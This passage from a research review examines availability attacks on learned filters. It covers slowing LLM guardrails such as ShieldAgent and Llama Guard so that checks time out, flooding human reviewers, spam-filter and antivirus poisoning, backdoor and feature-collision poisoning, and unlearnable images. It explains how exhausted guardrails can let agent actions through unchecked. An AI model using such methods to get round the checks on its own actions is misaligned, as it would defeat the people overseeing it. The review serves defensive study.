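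A guardrail that gives short answers held up much better. ShieldAgent, which checks the actions of agents that operate a desktop computer, normally writes about 170 tokens per check. Zhou and colleagues increased its output 18-fold, but only by forcing it to continue past its usual stopping point, which an attacker who can only put text on a web page couldn't do.

Short answers protect against delay but not against false positives. Llama Guard also gives a brief verdict, and Zhang and colleagues got it to block nearly every safe request. An owner who switches to such a guardrail may therefore trade one availability problem for another. Zhang and colleagues tested requests of 100 to 3,000 characters, and their attack worked less well on longer ones. An agent's guardrail may have to read far more text than that, so it is unclear how serious false positives would be for agents.

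### When the guardrail runs out of time

The obvious defence is to limit how long each check may take. The owner then has to decide whether the system allows or blocks an action when time runs out before the guardrail finishes. An attacker who slows the guardrail down can get harmful actions through if the system allows unchecked actions, or stop legitimate work if it blocks them.

Zhou and colleagues tried both policies on ten shopping tasks, with a limit of 30 seconds per check. Without an attack, the agent completed five tasks. When the system blocked every action whose check timed out, it blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks. When the system allowed these actions, the agent completed six tasks, but in one of them it entered payment details and placed an order while ten of its checks timed out. With only ten tasks, the differences in completed tasks could be due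 to chance, so the 34 blocked actions are clearer evidence of harm.

If a system allows unchecked actions, the attacker gets the same result as a spammer whose victim turns off the spam filter. In their test with several agents, Zhou and colleagues saw an exhausted guardrail let through malicious content that it would normally have blocked.

Gu and colleagues still consider hard limits valuable because they don't depend on recognising an attack. They cite *ReasoningBomb*, an attack that makes language models reason at great length and that evaded three kinds of detector at least 98% of the time. Asking the model to be brief is a much weaker defence, since the model may not follow the instruction. Hard limits do disadvantage legitimate users whose requests need unusually long analysis.

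A limit on each check also doesn't limit the total delay. In the shopping test, a normal check took 1.28 seconds, so 15 checks took about 19 seconds. If an attacker makes each check last just under the 30-second limit, the same 15 checks take more than seven minutes. The owner could also set a limit for the whole task, but would again have to decide what to do when time runs out.

Other systems built from several models face a similar choice. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) attacked a traffic-monitoring system in which one model finds people and vehicles in an image and passes them to other models for identification. Slightly altered images made the first model report many objects that weren't there, which overloaded the other models. The system slowed from about one image every two seconds to one every three minutes. Limiting the queues between the models restored the speed, but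 only because the system then discarded 96.7% of the detections. Ignoring low-confidence detections didn't help, because the first model reported the false objects with high confidence.

### Wearing out human reviewers

A system can ask a person whether to allow or block an action instead of deciding automatically, but attackers can then try to overwhelm the reviewers. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, includes this attack in *ATLAS* (2020), its regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry, *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, was added in 2021 and describes attackers who send data that increases the number of detections, so that analysts waste time reviewing and correcting them. It now also covers attackers who make AI agents produce large numbers of minor events or actions that need human approval.

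"Chaff" here has nearly the opposite purpose from the chaff in the experiments on network detectors, which was meant to prevent alarms. MITRE rates this technique "feasible", whereas it rates some others "demonstrated" or "realized". The entry for this technique lists no references.

Such flooding can also hide a real attack. Suppose an analyst takes a minute to check each alarm, and so can check 480 in an eight-hour day. If an attacker causes 1,000 false alarms and one more alarm is real, an analyst who checks them in random order has only a 48% chance of reaching the real one that day. The detector may still be working correctly, because the attacker's data could be the kind it should flag.

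MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity* describes a slower method, in which attackers feed a system data that worsens its performance until people lose confidence in it. The organisation may then waste time trying to fix the system and doing its work by hand.

*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes an attack meant to make a filter unusable without touching its training data. It targets websites that use two programs to check posts. The first is a classifier that decides, for example, whether a post is hate speech. The second, called an attack detector, looks for signs that someone has altered the wording to fool the classifier. If it finds any, a human moderator checks the post. RedHerring makes the detector raise an alarm while the classifier still labels the post correctly, so the moderator sees an apparently pointless warning.

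The attack first removes each word in turn to find the one that matters most to the classifier's decision. A language model then generates words to insert next to it. The attack tries these until one sets off the detector without changing the classifier's answer. If none does, it keeps the most promising word and moves to another place in the text.

Rusert tested the attack on news articles and film reviews from four datasets, using three detectors:

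| Detector | How it looks for an attack | Average fall in detector accuracy | Average rise in classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | Removes each word and measures how the classifier's scores change | 39 points | 3 points |
| FGWS | Replaces rare words with common synonyms and compares the scores | 62 points | 8 points |
| UAPAD | Adds a standard disturbance and checks whether the answer changes | 39 points | 8 points |

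Classifier accuracy rose because the attack rejected any word that would have caused a wrong answer. The detectors did worst on short reviews of about 20 words, where one extra word makes a bigger difference. The attacker needs to see the confidence scores of both programs, which a website would have little reason to reveal.

It is debatable whether these alarms are false. Someone has altered the text, so in one sense the detector is right, but Rusert counts the alarms as errors because the alteration didn't fool the classifier and the moderator had nothing to correct.

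To test the effect on people, Rusert showed three annotators the classifier's and detector's answers for 120 texts and asked whether each text was under attack. Their majority verdict agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts and 67% of texts altered to fool the classifier, but on only 41% of RedHerring texts. This shows that people often reject the detector's warnings about RedHerring texts, but not that they would stop trusting its other warnings or ask the website to remove it, as the attack intends.

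The detectors may also have been too unreliable for a busy website even without the attack. In one of the news tests, FGWS flagged 18% of unaltered texts and 69% of RedHerring texts. At 18%, a site with 10,000 ordinary posts a day would already have about 1,800 false alarms. Each RedHerring post can set off only one alarm, unlike text hidden in a shared template, so an attacker would have to add about 2,600 posts a day to double that number.

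Rusert's proposed defence is for the website to ignore the detector's alarm when the classifier is very confident. Ordinary attacks tend to lower that confidence by pushing the classifier towards a wrong answer, while RedHerring leaves it high. With a confidence threshold of about 0.9, FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring news texts rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, but the share of ordinary attacks it caught fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. Training a detector on examples of RedHerring helped much less. In three tests on short film reviews, WDR's accuracy rose from 3–11% to 12–16%.

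An attacker who knows about the confidence check could look for words that lower the classifier's confidence to just below 90% without changing its answer. Someone who wants to post hate speech could also exploit the check by altering the post so that the classifier is wrong but more than 90% confident, because the website will then ignore the detector's warning.

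## Have such attacks been made on deployed filters?

Most known attempts to poison a deployed filter aimed to get spam through. In the best-documented attack that made a filter block harmless items, someone fed altered copies of clean files to Microsoft's antivirus system in 2013. There seems to be no comparable account of a dictionary attack on a working spam filter.

The evidence varies in strength. An attack counts as observed if the operator or outside researchers detected it in a working system. It is alleged if someone has claimed it in court or in the press but not proved it, and demonstrated if researchers have carried it out only in experiments.

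### What spam filter developers believed

In the early 2000s, filter companies disagreed about whether poisoning worked. Graham-Cumming noticed in 2006 that their opinions matched what they were selling. Postini and Cloudmark, whose filters didn't use Bayesian statistics, both said that poisoning worked, and Postini warned that it could cause false positives. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said that poisoning had little or no effect. Graham-Cumming wasn't neutral either, as a member of the project behind POPFile, another Bayesian filter.

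Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". The evidence for this came mostly from integrity attacks, since only the 2004 experiment by Stern and colleagues had tried to cause false positives. One attack that Graham-Cumming tested for the review was certainly impractical. It used spam messages that each contained one made-up word, to dilute the evidence against all other spam words. The attacker needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages delivered.

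Five months later, an availability attack on POPFile needed only three messages. Unlike SpamBayes, POPFile counted every repetition of a word. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, chose a legitimate email containing the words "thanks", "next" and "end", and added these words 1,000 times to each of three spam messages. The words were typical enough of legitimate mail that POPFile let the spam through. When the user corrected these mistakes, POPFile learned thousands of new uses of the words in spam and then blocked the legitimate email. The spam score printed for that email matches one printed earlier for a different message, so it may be a copying error, but POPFile's way of counting words makes the result plausible.

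Unlike the dictionary attack, this one works well on users who train their filter only on its mistakes. It is also easy to defeat, because the filter can limit how often it counts a word in one message.

Spammers don't seem to have adopted either method. When the Berkeley paper reached the SpamBayes mailing list in April 2008, Mason wrote that there had been no sign of spammers using such attacks in the four years since the report with Stern. That is one developer's impression, but messages containing a whole dictionary would have been hard to overlook. Mason still thought RONI might be worth implementing. Another user replied that they already did something similar by intuition when training a filter by hand.

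Some poisoning may have happened by accident, because users who reported padded spam could have made their filters more suspicious of ordinary words.

### False "not spam" reports

A spammer who controls many accounts at an email provider can outvote the real users who report spam there. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) called this "vote gaming" in *Spam or ham?* and studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider. They found 1.1 million accounts that spammers had probably taken over and were using to vote "not spam" on incoming spam.

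Microsoft made a similar allegation in a 2010 lawsuit. Scarrow's *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (2010) says the defendants opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate. MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* adds that they allegedly moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day out of junk folders. An associate then cited the resulting statistics to Microsoft as proof that people wanted the mail, and Microsoft unblocked it. If the complaint is accurate, the false reports led both Microsoft's filter and its staff to treat spam as legitimate.

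In *Attacks against machine learning*, Google's Bursztein (2018) describes at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported massive amounts of spam as "not spam". These were poisoning attacks on the filter's integrity, which aimed to get spam through rather than make the filter unusable. Bursztein doesn't say whether any succeeded.

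Anyone who controls a million accounts could also report legitimate mail as spam, so these spammers had the means for a large availability attack. They probably had less reason to carry one out than the spammer Barreno and colleagues imagined, who wants users to turn their filter off. Users can't easily do that when the filter belongs to their email provider.

Bursztein reports that attackers abuse reporting systems to get legitimate content classified as abusive, for example to harm a competitor or take revenge, and calls this "feedback weaponization". The two examples given are less conclusive. In one, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017, but app ratings are not training examples for a filter. In the other, someone on a black-market forum discussed how to "use Google" to take out a competitor, which shows an intention but not a successful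 attack. The general statement is still valuable because Bursztein saw the attacks from the operator's side.

Among other defences, Bursztein recommends testing each retrained filter on a fixed, carefully chosen set of good and bad items before deploying it. Unlike RONI, this test measures the effect of all the new data together, so it could catch poisoned items that do harm only in combination. It would still miss most focused attacks.

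### The attack on Microsoft's antivirus system

Antivirus companies receive too many files for people to examine, so they automate much of the work. On 6 March 2013, someone poisoned Microsoft's automated system with hundreds of specially altered clean files. The next day, the system wrongly identified three harmless programs as malware, including an installer for a Brother printer and an Epson service. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that the errors affected hundreds of thousands of Microsoft's customers and that the company corrected them within eight hours.

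The slides for their talk, Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, explain how the attack worked:

1. The attacker took clean files and inserted fragments of the signatures that antivirus products use to recognise malware.
2. The attacker uploaded them through the anonymity network Tor to VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files and shares them with antivirus companies.
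3. Many companies passed the files on and wrote signatures for them.
4. Microsoft's system took the files for disguised malware and generated a signature from their clean code.
5. That signature also matched genuine programs on customers' computers.

The attack on Microsoft's system used the same principle as the allergy attack on Autograph. Like Autograph, Microsoft's system derived its rules from examples, so this was a poisoning attack. But Batchelder and Jia don't describe how the system's classifier worked, so it may not have been a learned filter in the strict sense.

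The attacker's purpose is also uncertain. Batchelder and Jia assumed that the attacker was looking for weaknesses in the automation and might use them later to get a chosen victim's program blocked. From late April the attacker sent about 2,000 more files, now filled with junk. Some matched the weak checksums in Microsoft's signatures, which nearly caused another false detection. Two of the altered files entered the August test collection of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. Companies then had an incentive to flag harmless files, because their products would score worse if they didn't.

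Microsoft responded by detecting such altered files automatically and writing only narrow signatures for them. It also strengthened the weak signatures by requiring them to match a file's cryptographic fingerprint. These changes make accidental matches much less likely, but a signature that matches only one file can't catch new variants of it.

### The allegations against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees had accused the Russian company Kaspersky Lab of secretly tricking rival products into flagging harmless files (Menn 2015, *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*). A fuller copy of the story, iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, adds their claim that the campaign lasted more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013. Kaspersky researchers allegedly spent weeks or months studying how a rival's product detected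 malware, then inserted malicious code into common programs and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal. The former employees said the company wanted to gain market share and punish rivals for copying its work.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said it had itself suffered false detections in 2012 after an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal. When Reuters asked about emails two weeks later, the company said they might not be genuine and repeated its denial.

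Kaspersky's responsibility for any of these attacks remains an allegation. iTnews notes that Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the attack on Microsoft, and Batchelder had told Microsoft's staff not to look for the culprit. Other companies had seen similar files. A former executive of the antivirus company AVG described several waves of them, usually four a year, over about four years. An executive at Avast suspected that malware writers were responsible and wanted to have some fun at the industry's expense.

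In 2010 Kaspersky ran a public experiment that showed how easily such an attack could work. It told VirusTotal that ten harmless files were malicious, and within a week and a half as many as 14 companies had declared them dangerous. Kaspersky's own statement puts the number of files at 20, which is consistent if it marked only half of them as malicious. A poisoner normally has to fool whoever labels the training data, but these companies were accepting a competitor's labels without checking them.

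Boris Sharov, chief executive of Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had run a similar test. It sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said openly that they were clean. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of the products did. Sharov doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked its rivals and questioned the timing of the accusations, given the poor relations between Russia and the United States. He argued that a company that analyses every file itself can't be fooled this way.

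### Reporting harmless texts as spam

Poisoning by false reports has also had mixed results in experiments on newer filters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SpamDam*, built a filter for text messages that learns from spam people post on the social networks Twitter and Weibo. An attacker could post harmless messages there and call them spam. To imitate this, the researchers added random tweets to the training data with the label "spam":

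| Share of spam examples that the attacker supplied | Spam caught | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 98.1% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 6.8% |
| 45% | 97.9% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 25.8% |

Li and colleagues consider 5% the most that a realistic attacker could supply. Up to that limit, the filter's recall, the share of spam it caught, fell by at most 1.60 percentage points, and its false-positive rate hardly changed, so the attack didn't make the filter unusable. But the tweets were chosen at random, so the result doesn't show how the filter would perform against messages designed to do damage. The filter also blocked 7.5% of harmless messages before any attack, which is close to the 10% that Barreno and colleagues considered unusable.

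A targeted version worked far better. The researchers inserted a brand name such as "google" into harmless tweets before labelling them as spam. With 1% of the data poisoned, the filter blocked up to 54% of other harmless tweets containing that name, while its overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Inserting the name into real spam also worked at low poisoning rates, and this is harder to stop because the labels are correct.

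Limiting how much each account can contribute, as Bursztein recommends, would make both attacks harder. The collection contained 76,577 spam messages from 60,941 accounts, or about 1.3 per account. Five per cent of those messages is about 3,800, so an attacker with 500 accounts would have to post nearly eight from each. Under a limit of two per account, the attacker would need about 1,900 accounts.

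### Incidents in 2026

Criminals now use false reports for extortion, a motive that Barreno and colleagues did not list. *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment* (Bradbury, September 2026) describes scammers who file fraudulent copyright complaints and then charge the account's owner to withdraw them. *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing* (Rijo, August 2026) reports two weeks of fake orders, refund demands and counterfeit complaints against a seller whose account Amazon then blocked. Both cases involve an attempt to get legitimate activity blocked, but there is no evidence that a learned filter, rather than a fixed rule or an employee, made either decision.

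Other wrongful bans had no known attacker. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta's automated moderation was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake. The same month, *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026) put the number of wrongful bans on the chat service Discord at about 8,200.

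In October, Instagram suspended the account of the American protest movement No Kings. Its engineers traced the suspension to "reading" activity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026). Torff's *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) explains that a tool based on the AI model Claude had requested profiles, posts and hashtags in rapid bursts that resembled bot traffic. Meta apologised for an error and did not describe the activity as an attack.

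The cases with an attacker, real or simulated, differ in both evidence and aim:

| Case | Evidence | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| "Not spam" votes at a web mail provider | Observed | Let spam in |
| "Not spam" reports to Gmail | Observed | Let spam in |
| "Not spam" reports to Hotmail | Alleged in court | Let spam in |
| Altered files sent to Microsoft | Observed | Block clean files, or learn how to |
| Kaspersky's campaign against rivals | Alleged and denied | Block clean files |
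| False reports against competitors' content | Observed, with few details | Block good content |
| False complaints against Instagram users | Observed, but no learned filter identified | Block good accounts |
| False complaints against an Amazon seller | Alleged, and no learned filter identified | Block a good account |
| Poisoning of POPFile, Bogofilter and SpamDam | Demonstrated | Block good messages |

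### What a lack of reports can show

A lack of reported attacks is good evidence that none happened only if someone would probably have noticed them and made them public. For example, if you think there is a 20% chance that attackers have used a certain method, and such attacks would become public nine times out of ten, hearing of none lowers that chance to about 2%. If they would become public only one time in 20, the chance falls only to 19%.

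Dictionary attacks on personal spam filters are closer to the first case. The messages are enormous, they stay in the user's own training data, and the developers of open-source filters discuss problems in public. Mason's remark is therefore reasonable evidence that such attacks were rare before 2008. It is much weaker evidence about commercial filters, whose operators keep their training data private and rarely disclose attacks on it.

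Focused attacks are closer to the second case. Jonker and colleagues point out that a user may train the filter on the attacker's messages and then delete them, which leaves no visible trace. The user also has no reason to complain about a missing email they weren't expecting. Recipients do see spam that gets through, so the public record probably overrepresents integrity attacks relative to availability attacks.

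Even an operator looking for an attack may not be able to identify one. After the events of March 2013, Microsoft searched three months of data for signs that someone had used its antivirus product as a weapon. Batchelder and Jia reported six suspicious events and "nothing conclusive". Security executives told Reuters that the total damage was hard to assess because antivirus products produce false positives for many reasons and companies often catch them after only a few customers have been affected. Outsiders know even less. Discord's wrongful bans began in May, and the press reported them in July. Without the company's explanation, nobody outside it could have told the bug from an attack.

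## Why did research turn away from availability attacks after 2013?

In 2013, Biggio and others published *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, about attacks that alter the input to a trained model. The same year, Szegedy and others showed that changes almost invisible to a person can make a neural network misclassify an image. These altered images became known as adversarial examples.

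Researchers continued to work on availability attacks after 2013, publishing indiscriminate poisoning attacks at about the same rate as before. But work on other attacks grew much faster, and few of the new papers dealt with filters.

### Counting the attacks

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, reviewed more than 100 papers on poisoning and listed the known attacks on image classifiers. Sorted by year of publication, the list gives these counts:

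| Year | Indiscriminate | Targeted | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2013–2014 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015–2016 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2018 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2019 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2020 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 2021 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 9 | 18 |

The totals could change by one or two, because some papers describe more than one kind of attack. For example, the 2017 paper by Muñoz-González and colleagues covers both indiscriminate and targeted poisoning but appears only in the first column.

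Thirteen of the 16 indiscriminate attacks in the table date from after 2013, or about 1.6 a year. The table leaves out earlier work on spam filters, worm signatures and network detectors, but the survey cites only six such papers from 2006 to 2010, or 1.2 a year.

Every attack in the table before 2017 is indiscriminate, but the indiscriminate share fell to 7 of 17 from 2017 to 2019 and to 3 of 20 in 2020 and 2021. If research did turn away from these attacks, it did so several years after 2013, and backdoors account for most of the shift.

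These counts are weak evidence about availability attacks in the Berkeley sense, since an indiscriminate attack on an image classifier doesn't have to cause false positives. Cinà and colleagues' short list of poisoning research in computer security is better evidence. It has five papers on spam filtering, one on network traffic and three on malware detection, with attacks and defences mixed together. Three of the five spam papers appeared in 2018 or 2019, so some research on filters continued, though very little.

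Meanwhile, the literature on adversarial examples grew very large. Carlini's public list of papers on the subject (2018) had more than 1,000 entries by November 2019. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, it had 13,697 when it stopped updating in September 2025. Waseda's continuation of the list added 2,806 papers in the following year, or about eight a day. The list overstates the number of papers on altered images because it includes work on poisoning and jailbreaks. It also aims to be complete, whereas a survey selects papers. Even with these differences, 13 indiscriminate attacks in eight years is very few by comparison.

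Part of this growth reflects the growth of AI research. Five leading conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). AI security was also a very small field in 2014. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified 1,162 papers cited by 16 reviews of AI security and privacy. Few of these papers, on either attacks or defences, appeared before about 2015, and attack papers outnumbered defence papers from 2016.

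Few researchers studied availability attacks to begin with. Many more people then entered the field, and most of them worked on something else. So researchers probably did not abandon one subject for another.

### Would a poisoned model fail its first test?

Someone who trains a model usually tests it on fresh data before using it. If poisoning has made the model visibly inaccurate, the owner won't deploy it, so the attack fails.

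Cinà and colleagues make this argument about outsourced training, in which a customer pays another company to train a model and then checks the result. A malicious trainer has to deliver a model accurate enough to pass the check. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, a shorter article by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), gives this as the main reason researchers designed indiscriminate attacks for other settings. The table in their survey supports this, since about half of the backdoor attacks it lists assume outsourced training and none of the indiscriminate ones do.

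They were explaining which attack suits which setting, though, not why a whole field changed direction. Applying their argument to spam filters is a later inference, and the argument is weaker there. People usually start using a personal filter as soon as they retrain it, without testing it first. Those who do test it may look only at overall accuracy, which the weakest dictionary attack on SpamBayes lowered by about six points. A separate test on legitimate mail would reveal that attack immediately, because it made the filter misclassify a third of those messages.

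Even a separate test may not reveal an attack on a detector of rare events. Suppose an attacker doubles a detector's false-positive rate from 0.001% to 0.002%, the level at which half of the alarms at Axelsson's installation would be false. A test on 10,000 harmless records would produce an average of 0.2 false alarms instead of 0.1, so most such tests would produce none, with or without the attack. To have a reasonable chance of noticing the change, the owner would need about a million harmless records, which would produce about 20 false alarms instead of 10.

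The attacker can also benefit when a poisoned filter fails the test. If the poison stays in the training data, every newly trained filter fails, and the owner has to keep using the old one while spammers change their tactics and legitimate mail changes too. Blocking updates does less damage than ruining the filter at once, but the damage may last longer.

An attacker can also make a model less available by slowing it down. Cinà and others did this in 2022 with "sponge poisoning". The slower model still passes an accuracy test because its answers are correct.

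The validation argument explains quite well why people who studied outsourced training preferred backdoors, but it explains much less about filters that learn continuously from strangers' messages.

### Cheaper attacks on neural networks

Indiscriminate poisoning did little damage to neural networks in early experiments, and finding effective poison took a lot of computation. Cinà and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it was still unclear whether such attacks could seriously harm neural networks in practice. They also criticised two of the more successful attacks for assuming that the attacker controls almost the entire training set.

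Heavy computation alone can't explain the shift, because targeted poisoning also required it at first. The first targeted attack in the table, published by Koh and Liang in 2017, took as much computation as the 2012 attack on support vector machines. But researchers soon found feature collision, a method for targeted attacks that needed less computation.

It applies when the victim takes a finished network and retrains only its last layer. The rest of the network, φ, turns each image into a list of features. The attacker picks a target image z and an ordinary training image x from another class, then looks for a small change δ that makes their features nearly identical:

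min over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(z)‖²

The altered image still looks like x and keeps x's correct label. The retrained layer learns to give that label to anything with those features, including the target. The attacker does not have to simulate the victim's training, but this shortcut fails if the victim retrains the whole network, because φ then changes.

An indiscriminate attacker can't easily use this method, because one altered image can resemble one target but not every image in the test set. A backdoor is even easier to carry out, since the simplest kind requires no optimisation and almost no knowledge of the model. The attacker pastes a small pattern onto some training images and changes their labels.

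This explanation fits the dates better than most. Targeted attacks and backdoors appear in 2017, and backdoors outnumber all other attacks by 2020. But it doesn't explain why so little happened between 2013 and 2016, when hardly anyone had tried to poison a large neural network. It also doesn't apply to SpamBayes, which an attacker could poison by sending emails filled with dictionary words.

### Do hidden failures offer attackers more?

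Backdoors and targeted poisoning leave a model accurate on ordinary inputs, so its owner has little reason to suspect an attack. Cinà and colleagues stress this when they compare the three kinds of attack, and it is a good reason for defenders to worry about these two.

Whether stealth makes integrity attacks more attractive depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to get a piece of malware past a detector has good reason to keep the detector running. A spammer who wants filters switched off gains nothing from a hidden failure. But availability attacks can benefit from stealth too, as when a business owner wants a filter to block a rival's orders without anyone noticing.

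Backdoors also gave other researchers more to do. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues sort defences against poisoning into six families, two of which make sense only if the attack involves a trigger or a specially chosen target. One reconstructs the trigger, for example by searching for a small pattern that pushes many different images into the same class. The other screens inputs after deployment, which is useless against an indiscriminate attack because the inputs are clean. They found no tests against indiscriminate attacks for two other families, which inspect or repair a finished model. They found around fifty defences against backdoors whose trigger is a simple patch.

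The available tools also favoured targeted and backdoor attacks. In June 2022 the largest software library for poisoning research included several of these, but only one indiscriminate attack, from 2012. A NIST competition supplied a large collection of models, each labelled as poisoned or not, so a student could quickly test a new backdoor defence.

Zhang argues that academic incentives favour new attacks, since a paper can be publishable for showing one new way a system fails, while a defence has to hold up against many attacks. By that standard, the dictionary attack was no longer novel after 2008. But the same incentive should also reward attacks that make a new kind of filter unusable, and it did once guardrails became common. Applying Zhang's argument here is speculative, because the paper doesn't discuss availability attacks.

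### The pull of image benchmarks

Most research on poisoning used images. According to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), most papers on adversarial attacks and defences at machine learning venues also used images, even though those venues cover every kind of data.

A standard image dataset lacks nearly everything that makes an availability attack work. The training set is fixed, so the model isn't retrained each week on data sent by strangers. There is no operator to get tired of false alarms. False positives also have no obvious meaning in MNIST, because none of the ten digits is the "harmless" class and misreading a 7 as a 1 counts the same as the reverse.

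This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the experiments, and researchers didn't give it as a reason. There is also some evidence against it. The TREC and Enron email collections were available all along, and several poisoning papers after 2013 used email. Most of these, including the one by Muñoz-González and colleagues, reported only the overall error rate, which doesn't show how many of the misclassified messages were legitimate. The way researchers usually measured error probably mattered more than a shortage of suitable data.

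### Filters that outsiders can't study

Research may also have turned away from these attacks because email filtering moved from people's own computers to a few large providers, which have far more training data than a single user. Contaminating 1% of the training data takes about 100 messages for an inbox of 10,000, but would take ten million for a provider that trained on a billion.

Spammers have had the resources to send ten million messages. Ramachandran and colleagues found 1.1 million accounts at one web mail provider that spammers had probably taken over, and about nine messages from each would reach that total. But the larger training set protects words that a filter trained on less mail would have seen only a few times, so the attacker might also need a higher contamination rate to do the same damage.

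The move may have affected researchers more than attackers. Anyone could download SpamBayes, poison it and publish the results, but nobody outside Google can do that with Gmail's filter. Jonker and colleagues decided against testing their attack on the live service. Research on false positives revived when guardrails such as Llama Guard became available for download, as one would expect if lack of access had been the obstacle.

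Still, this evidence is circumstantial. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* doesn't mention the change in email filtering, and it is hard to know how many researchers would have worked on spam if Gmail's filter had been open to them.

### Did the lack of real attacks matter?

Perhaps researchers lost interest because nobody seemed to be attacking filters this way. Mason remarked in 2008 that spammers weren't using such methods, which may have discouraged some people. The public record since then has few clear cases.

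But a lack of incidents didn't discourage research on backdoors. Cinà and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from its users, and extremists who submitted mislabelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search, as evidence that poisoning happens in practice. They also mention an attack on search suggestions. None of these examples involves a hidden trigger. If real incidents had guided the research, there would probably be more work on crude poisoning through public input and less on invisible patterns in photographs.

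Companies were interested too. Cinà and colleagues cite a study in which firms that use machine learning named data poisoning as the threat they feared most. The same article opens with a focused attack, in which a competitor makes a customer's spam filter discard a supplier's promotions. Fourteen years after the Berkeley experiments, specialists still chose this example to explain poisoning to outsiders.

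### What continued under other names

Some of the work continued in fields where researchers didn't describe it as research on availability attacks. Researchers in robust statistics continued to study how much error a given share of bad data can cause, the question behind ANTIDOTE and later *Sever*. Koh and Liang's 2017 targeted attack also used influence functions, a tool from robust statistics for measuring how much each data point affects a result.

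Indiscriminate attacks returned with federated learning, which is a more natural setting for them because one malicious participant can make the shared model worse for everybody. Cinà and colleagues list 11 papers on poisoning in federated learning up to 2021, nearly as many as all the indiscriminate attacks on image classifiers after 2013, although some of the 11 concern backdoors. The subject is still active, and the August 2026 entries in the list from Waseda University include several papers on it, as well as one on contaminated training data for detectors in industrial plants.

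The phrase "availability attack" itself survived mainly in a third field, where it acquired a different meaning.

### Data that others can't learn from

Photographers, artists and companies publish images that other people use to train models without permission. A publisher can try to prevent this by altering every image slightly before releasing it. A person sees no difference, but a model trained on the altered images does badly on ordinary ones. Researchers call such images "unlearnable".

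Suppose someone publishes 10,000 photos, half of cats and half of dogs, after adding one faint pattern to every cat photo and another to every dog photo. A neural network trained on them can tell the two groups apart by the patterns alone, which are much easier to learn than what the animals look like. It does very well in training but can only guess on new photos, because they don't have the patterns.

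One common method finds the changes by solving

min over δ of [ min over θ of L(x + δ, y, θ) ], with no pixel changed by more than ε

where L is the training loss, θ the model, x the images, y their labels and δ the changes. Ordinary poisoning tries to make the victim's loss as high as possible. This method makes the training loss as low as possible, so that the model has nothing left to learn from the images themselves.

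The weakness is that the publisher has to alter nearly every image. If 2,000 of the 10,000 photographs are clean, the patterns don't help classify those, so the network has to learn what cats and dogs look like. Yu and Sakuma found in *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2025) that earlier methods became much less effective when as little as 20% of the training data was clean. Anyone who wants to use the images can therefore mix in clean ones from another source.

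Yu and Sakuma designed an attack that works better on mixed data. They give the publisher's images random wrong labels and train a deliberately bad model on these and some clean images. They then adjust the changes to the correctly labelled images so that training on them produces nearly the same model. If θ(δ) is the model that results from the altered and clean images together, and θ_bad is the bad model, they solve

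min over δ of d( θ(δ), θ_bad )

where d measures the distance between the two models' parameters. Lu and colleagues had also started from a bad model in their 2023 poisoning attack. According to Yu and Sakuma, theirs was the first method of this kind to cause a performance drop of more than 30% when some of the data was clean. The publisher needs extra images similar to the clean ones that the other side will use, or has to set some aside for the purpose.

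Other methods need no model. One blurs every image in a class with the same small random filter, so the type of blur reveals the class. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (Huang, Styborski and colleagues, 2024) adds a second filter that partly undoes the blur. The images look sharper, but the remaining distortion still differs from class to class.

The protection is far from complete. Models that first learn from unlabelled images, by comparing differently cropped and coloured versions of the same picture, ignore many of the added patterns. Huang and colleagues report that such models still classified clean images with about 70% accuracy after training on images blurred by the earlier method. Compressing the images before training also removes much of the effect of several protection methods. The publisher has the harder task, because they can't change an image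 once other people have copied it, while those people can try new training methods as they appear.

### How the term changed its meaning

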